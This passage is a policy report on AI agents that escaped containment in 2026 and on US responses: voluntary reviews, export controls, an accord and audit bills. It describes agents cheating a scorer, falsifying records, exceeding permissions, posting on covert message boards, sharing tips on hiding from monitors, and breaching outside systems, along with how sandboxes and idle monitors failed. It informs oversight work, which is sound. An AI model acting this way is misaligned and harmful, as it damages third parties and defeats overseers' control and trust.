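# How the United States and the European Union are responding to AI agents that escape containment: testing, containment standards and oversight

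## What containment failures are and what happened in 2026

AI developers train and test their models inside closed computing environments, so that anything a model does wrong stays inside. A containment failure occurs when an AI agent acts outside the environment or permissions its developer set. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, each disclosed failures in which their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which laws define by training compute, developer revenue or capability. The largest failure was the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets.

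Governments reacted quickly. Members of Congress released a bill within days. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. What the law could have done about the incidents depends on which model was running, what stage of its life cycle it had reached, and who found out when.

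### Terms

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things like run code or browse the web, over many steps and with little human direction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines agents a little more loosely, as systems that accomplish tasks "by autonomously interacting with the world".

On 8 May 2026, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to several files on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because it was working in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent should have stopped and reported the missing files, but it kept going for a long time and eventually tried to reach the internet through an internal service meant to supply it with software. The attempt failed, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

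The sandbox held that day, so the limit on what the agent could reach was intact, but the agent had exceeded the separate limit on what it had permission to do. Some of the year's later incidents involved a broken technical barrier. In others the barrier was missing by mistake, or the agents had legitimate access to the web and used it for things nobody had approved.

Loss of control is the wider risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The spreadsheet agent did not come close to this, since OpenAI could have ended the run at any moment. Several laws and bills name the risk. One House bill, introduced on 23 July, lists it among the emergencies in which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A containment failure is some evidence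 about loss of control, and the strength of that evidence depends on how long the failure lasts and whether anyone notices.

A model goes through roughly four stages: training, testing, internal deployment and public use. During training, the developer is still shaping the model's behaviour. Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model's abilities and behaviour before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model inside the company, for instance to write code, often before any release. The spreadsheet agent was in training, but the same behaviour could occur at any stage, and a law that applies only from release would not cover cases that occur earlier.

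### The breach of Hugging Face

The July breach grew out of a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI uses results from such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. When it first disclosed the breach, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the usual filters against hacking for this test to measure the most its models could do. That is a defensible way to measure ability, but it meant that containment depended mostly on the sandbox.

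The first warning signs came two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note on the internal software service asking other agents for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents had used what they learned there to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. By OpenAI's account, the people leading the response still did not understand the message board's significance.

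Within about a day, agents had regained internet access through a previously unknown flaw in the same software and built a new message board. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public web and posted them for the others. On 11 July, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of those servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July gained administrator access to a cluster of machines there. A second internal model took part in that last intrusion, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

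Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm about OpenAI's internal systems led to the investigation that connected the two events. By the time OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, the break-in had been over for about a week. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

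OpenAI first described the main model as "pre-release". A week later it added that the model was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release. A small number of staff used it for research. This clarification matters legally because a duty to test models before release would not apply to a model the developer does not plan to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, though the copies under test ran with reduced safeguards.

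### What METR found

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They drew on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and the more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had communicated through the board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were instances of the internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

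OpenAI at first described the attack as a hunt for test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer checked how an agent had got its flag and failed any that had not used the intended weakness. So they spent days looking for ways to fool that check, and searched Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

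These agents had what they needed on the first night, but they kept misbehaving.

Broken tasks contributed to the problem, much as they did with the spreadsheet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR cites an estimate from the test's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way.

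The reviewers could also read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Many agents recognised there that the attack lay outside their task but joined anyway. In one case that OpenAI published, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, paused, and then carried on after another agent posted the word "GO". A few refused and left. METR also found that around 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, all of them small trials. These efforts were aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, noted in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That makes the episode look less like a bid to escape human control and more like cheating on an enormous scale, though Hugging Face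 still had to clean up after it.

OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. The review did not cover the May training runs, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The team had six days on site, up from a planned two, and could read only a small fraction of the transcripts themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to do most of the reading, and METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model had misled them.

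In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reported that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, believed OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told her that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI’s discretion". METR conceded part of this, writing that while drafting it had kept in mind the risk of putting companies off inviting outsiders in future, but that it stood by its conclusions. The main numbers look sound, because the team traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The review could not address whether OpenAI should have caught all this sooner.

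### OpenAI's own explanation

The main source on that question is OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. OpenAI identified four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and readily taking on goals from other agents. It found that severe unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it believes the unauthorised message boards began as a side effect of the training to work with other agents.

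OpenAI had protections that it did not apply to this test. When it later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI had also built systems that monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, but they were not running during the test. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the claim is about the monitoring OpenAI had in late August, after weeks of studying the incident, and METR's terms did not let it check. An alert also might not have prevented the breach, since staff received one in June and let that run continue.

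OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused one kind of training on the models it was preparing for release, and as of 26 August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

### The other incidents

**The German website.** From May 2026, a separate group of OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German site for programmers that anyone can edit, as another message board. They shared tips on cheating at their tasks and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, agents made backups. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found the traces in late August and counted more than 15,000 edits. Reuters reported the findings on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). A few days later, Fortune (2026) noted that these agents had permission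 to use the web, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox. The same article covered twelve more websites that agents had reached.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki episode for weeks and kept quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said the episode had no connection with Hugging Face. On 5 September it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Two days later the European Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when it had arrived. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and Ryan said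 the company had refused to answer. Nolan describes the agents as working on evaluation tasks and names no model.

**The Australian Medicare portal.** Much less is public about this case. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates it to 18 June 2026. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Australian officials said it accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Information Age reported in November 2026, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the government learned of the incident only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It is unclear whether the agent was running on a released model or who it was working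 for.

**Anthropic's tests.** OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of the announcement had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Axios identified the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Mythos 5 had reached customers by June.

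Here the agents did not have to defeat the barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that a misconfiguration had left the internet open and that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. It is therefore unclear how far the models mistook real systems for part of the simulation. These circumstances make the models' behaviour somewhat less alarming than in OpenAI's case, but they make the testing arrangements rather more alarming.

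In September Anthropic added a fourth case from the same testing partner. It dated from January, but nobody had found it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Like METR, it was relying on a model to judge the behavior of related models. It found nothing else as serious, and wrote that by then it had notified all the affected parties.

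On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The stage at which each failure occurred

Most of these failures happened during training or testing, and only the Medicare case might have come from ordinary use. This is a problem for any law that starts to apply at release, and the EU's AI Act contains an exemption for research. Whether a model was on the market is also not a very useful distinction, because in several cases released and unreleased models did the same things in the same test.

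| Incident | Stage | Had the model been released? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first message board and internet access, from May | Training, then testing | No, for the research model later behind the July breach |
| German website, from May | Training or testing | Unclear |
| Medicare portal, June | Unclear (a research task) | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July | Testing | Main model no, and OpenAI never meant to release it; GPT-5.6 Sol yes |
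| Anthropic's four cases, the earliest in January | Testing, in an outside partner's environment | Mixed: Mythos 5 had reached customers by June; one was an internal research model |
| UK AI Security Institute test, reported in August | Testing, by a government body | Yes, by June |

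## Voluntary federal reviews and the use of export controls

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no federal statute required a developer to show a frontier model to the government before running or releasing it. The executive branch had a small testing centre with no power to compel anyone, and a new executive order that invited developers to submit their models. It also had export-control law, and its use of that law in June had led to two of Anthropic's models going offline worldwide. Since the breach, it has added a signed pledge and a task force.

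### The testing centre in the Commerce Department

The federal body that evaluates frontier models is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration has renamed it twice without giving it new powers. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

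CAISI can test what a developer gives it. It can't demand a model, inspect the sandbox where a company trains one, or delay a release, and a company could withdraw from its agreement without breaking any law. Several bills in Congress would give CAISI binding powers.

CAISI also has little money and no settled leadership. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported on 8 November that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April a new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Unlike a regulator, CAISI can't order anyone to do anything, so most of its influence came from those published findings.

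The White House is also becoming more involved in running the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, critics said that politics could now alter or mute the centre's findings. Others argued that being nearer the president could bring it prominence and perhaps funding. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening while the centre publishes nothing.

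### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. He had called off a signing on 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The text seems to have changed little after that, as Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the final version was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

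A developer can start the process by asking the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. The decision is based on a classified benchmark of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. The order does not define "covered frontier model", but the law firm Steptoe, in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*, expected the term to cover highly capable general-purpose models with security-relevant skills and exclude routine business software.

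If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days end at this first limited release, which may come well before the public launch. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

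The order sets no pass mark and no consequences for a bad result. It gives no official the power to delay a release, and it states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework, and reports of a White House framework appeared in August. A framework built on this order could set procedures but could not require developers to take part.

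This process would have done very little to prevent the breach of Hugging Face. Most of the attacking agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no release date to count back 30 days from. OpenAI could still have asked the NSA to assess the model. The assessment would have measured how well the model hacks, which is useful to know because the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. But it would not have shown that the agents could leave each other messages or that OpenAI's monitoring was off.

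The rest of the attackers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, so a review of this kind could have covered that model. But the copies in the attack ran with reduced safeguards in a faulty sandbox, and no one could have predicted either from a preview of the model's abilities.

The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those "employing AI agents". The main statute it cites, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access without authorisation. This requirement fits a criminal who sends an agent to attack a hospital much better than a company that loses track of its own test.

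An earlier order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), did cover models in training, whether or not their developers planned to release them. President Biden issued it in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. Companies training the largest models had to report their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests, including tests for self-replication. The order might well have covered OpenAI's research model, but reporting alone would not have made the sandbox more secure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

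### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration imposed a licensing requirement on a single company ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any such requirement. It could legally do so because the disclaimer covers only what its own section of the order authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own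 foreign employees.

The trigger for the export controls was a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, which researchers at Amazon had found. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick warned in his letter to Anthropic that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, as Kim reported in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the finding was serious. In the company's tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier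 for others to test.

The document was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for specified exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that risk ending up with the military intelligence services of certain countries.

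The Commerce Department stretched its export rules in two ways. For the first time, it treated a model itself, rather than its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had taken the view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but found no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreigner.

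**Why everyone lost access.** US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Access for a French engineer in San Francisco therefore required a licence, just as it did for a customer in Paris. The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and block only foreign nationals.

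On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not change the controls on Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The withdrawal letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly covers deemed exports. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick tied the withdrawal to promises by Anthropic, including one to proactively look for and fix security problems. The company also committed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share information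 about jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government testing.

Fable had already undergone voluntary review before the Commerce Secretary restricted it. For weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government and others to attack the model's safeguards, spending thousands of hours in total. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the Secretary to restrict the model. Only Anthropic has given this account of CAISI's view.

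### What export law can reach when a model escapes

Export controls regulate who receives a technology, but an agent that escapes inside the United States usually does not give the technology to anyone. When OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, the model itself stayed on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face gained no ability to use the model, so even Commerce's broad theory from June, that access counts as export, does not obviously apply. The letter to Anthropic also covered "in-country transfers", but the regulations define those as changes of user or use within a foreign country.

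The agents on the German wiki and in the Australian Medicare portal acted across a border, but it would be hard to call that an export of the model. In the German case, text about cheating at tasks crossed the border, not the model itself.

Export-control law would fit better if a model copied its weights to a server abroad, or to one that a foreign national controlled. If the Commerce Department had already put those weights under export controls, it could treat the copy as an unlicensed export. That could give developers a reason to guard the weights closely. But any penalty would come only after the transfer, and an agent can do a great deal of damage without moving its weights.

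Commerce could also use a licence requirement as leverage. The June letter applied to Anthropic's employees as well as its customers, so a similar letter could in principle cover a model used only inside the company that developed it. Commerce could then offer licences on condition that the developer fix its sandbox. Without that condition, foreign researchers would lose access to the model, while American researchers would keep testing it in the same insecure sandbox. Some bills would instead let officials order a shutdown directly.

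### The September accord and the SI Force

By September the administration was dealing with reports of out-of-control agents, and it again chose a voluntary measure. On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with OpenAI's president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court would enforce it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the event that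 how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

A body to oversee AI policy, the "Super Intelligence Force" or SI Force, followed on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, would lead it. Its first action responded to another failure in testing. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. By mid-October the group had begun work under a 120-day deadline and had told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

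That instruction addresses containment failures more directly than anything else the executive branch has done. It applies to what agents do, whether or not anyone plans to release the model. But a presidential task force has only the powers that its members' agencies already hold. The FTC, for example, can investigate companies that deceive consumers, but that power does not amount to a general duty to report escapes.

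The group's membership has also drawn criticism. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the absence of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could hamper work with critical infrastructure operators. CISA has a formal role in the June order, so its absence from the later group is hard to explain. Authority has also become concentrated in one person. On 23 November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would also run the cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent head. The NSA consults the head of that office, among other officials, when it decides which models are covered.

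The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines after a meeting with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

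The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They start a month before the standards are due, and the company that hires them writes those standards. As of 8 November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their commitments. The December dates only partly address this, by letting outsiders see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year.

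Even so, the accord suits the 2026 incidents better than the June order does, because internal controls can cover a model at any stage, even if it is never released. An auditor who had asked OpenAI in June whether its chain-of-thought monitors were running during cyber tests could have learned that they were not. Under the accord, however, the company decides whether an auditor is free to ask such questions.

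### Approval without rules

One argument for this approach is speed. Congress was still working on its bills in early December, while the White House needed only a single meeting to get six rival companies to promise outside audits. CAISI tested Anthropic's new classifier within the 18 days that the export controls lasted, and few formal licensing processes move that fast. The approach can also make use of classified expertise. The NSA presumably knows things about foreign hacking that it can't put in a public standard but can use in a secret benchmark. Developers may also be more candid with testers who have no power to punish them.

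That last advantage weakens once another part of the government can punish them, as it did in June. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still under export controls, another AI developer announced that it had shown the government what its next models could do. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, quotes it as calling this a "short-term step" and the strongest path to wider availability. The company might have agreed anyway, but a company in that position has strong reasons not to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already described the June order as voluntary in form, with a review window that the government manages. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their Lawfare analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone Call".

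A developer in this system does not know what standard it has to meet, because the NSA's threshold is classified and, as Anthropic pointed out, governments have no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak must be before they act. The secrecy also invites suspicion about the government's motives. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Commerce could have responded by publishing its reasons, but it did not publish even the order.

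Commerce's decisions are also hard to appeal, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the usual statutory route for challenging agencies in court. A challenger is mostly left to argue that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the government's authority, but negotiation between Anthropic and the government brought the models back.

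Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This position also serves Anthropic's interests, since rules that bind every developer equally would bind its competitors too. I still think Anthropic is right about the June episode, given how little the government was willing to explain.

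The argument that reviews depend on secret expertise is weaker for containment than for hacking. An outside engineer without a security clearance could have found the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests or the idle monitors at OpenAI, if someone had the right to order an inspection.

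## Bills built on company safety plans and independent auditors

One group of bills in Congress would create a right of inspection. AI developers would write plans for managing the worst risks from their models. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, would check each plan and report to officials. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, developed this approach and promotes it to lawmakers.

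Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put the idea into a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. On 23 July they introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require large developers to register with the government, but not to wait for approval before training or releasing a model. Other bills, such as the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would make release depend on testing or approval. A House bill of 25 June covers reporting of dangerous capabilities.

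### How an audit would work

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require developers above a certain size to write, publish and follow a safety plan, which it calls a "frontier AI framework". The plan would have to explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days of enactment.

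The bill requires two kinds of audit. Every "large" developer must hire a third party once a year to check whether it has followed its own plan. A "very large" developer must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough. The IVO reports at least every six months.

Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against benefits that the developer has an incentive to overstate. This is harder than auditing financial accounts, which an auditor can compare with bank records. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate.

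If an IVO had examined OpenAI in early June 2026 and found that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running during cyber tests, it would have sent its report to the Under Secretary and OpenAI at the same time. OpenAI would have had 14 days to describe its planned response, and the IVO would then have had seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, OpenAI would have had to send the government a summary that included this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report. All this could have happened before 11 July, when the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. But a report in April would have come too early to catch the agents, which left their first notes for each other on 12 May, and waiting until August would have been too late to help.

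The bill makes some provision for problems that arise between reports. An IVO that decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must report this within seven days, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a serious incident. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model under emergency powers.

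### Where the process can fail

A company's safety plan may have little substance. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary on the June draft by Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, gives the example of xAI. The company complies with California's transparency law by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. Federal minimum requirements could prevent that, but none of the nine topics that the July bill lists for the plan is about sandboxes or monitoring agents. The closest is cybersecurity, which covers only protecting model weights from tampering or transfer. The Under Secretary could add containment by regulation but would not have to. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because the government can fine them for breaking their own plans.

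The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock, writing about the audit duty in Illinois's new law, expects this to produce a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The law requires only that auditors follow generally accepted standards and have "demonstrated competence". The July bill uses nearly the same wording for its annual compliance audit and doesn't require the auditor to have a licence. It forbids the company and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but a company that dislikes one year's result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

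IVOs would be under stronger pressure to be honest. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had verified lacked acceptable precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That would give it a good reason to report every weakness it finds. But it would also want to keep its client, so its honesty would depend largely on whether it believed the threat of revocation. If only two or three IVOs existed, officials might hesitate to revoke a licence.

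The bill makes licensed IVOs, but not developers, immune from lawsuits over catastrophic losses, except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. A bank that lost $2 billion because an IVO knowingly ignored a flaw could not sue the IVO. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would vouch for a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but this seems more than they need.

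The office that grants the licences may also be weak. The June draft gave the job to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its current budget. The July bill gives the job to the new Under Secretary and authorises no funding, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". A slow office would delay the hiring of IVOs, because very large developers need not hire one until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity is licensed. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, and the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and licensed an IVO the same day, these developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one.

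The bill would give an IVO clearly better access than METR had in its review of the Hugging Face breach, for which OpenAI set the limits. An IVO could at any time request access to whatever unredacted records, staff and systems were "reasonably necessary", and a refusal could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The annual auditor gets similar access, but the company can restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on company premises.

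The weakest step is what happens after an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate. Bullock pointed out that the June draft left this unclear. A company could be fined for refusing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it might not have to act on the auditor's advice. The July bill requires the company to describe its response and the IVO to judge it, but still does not clearly penalise a company for ignoring the IVO. Regulations could specify when corrective action is mandatory, though the clause that allows this is among the rules for licensing IVOs, so it may not bind developers. The Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but most of the 2026 failures would fall short of that threshold.

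### From the June draft to the July bill

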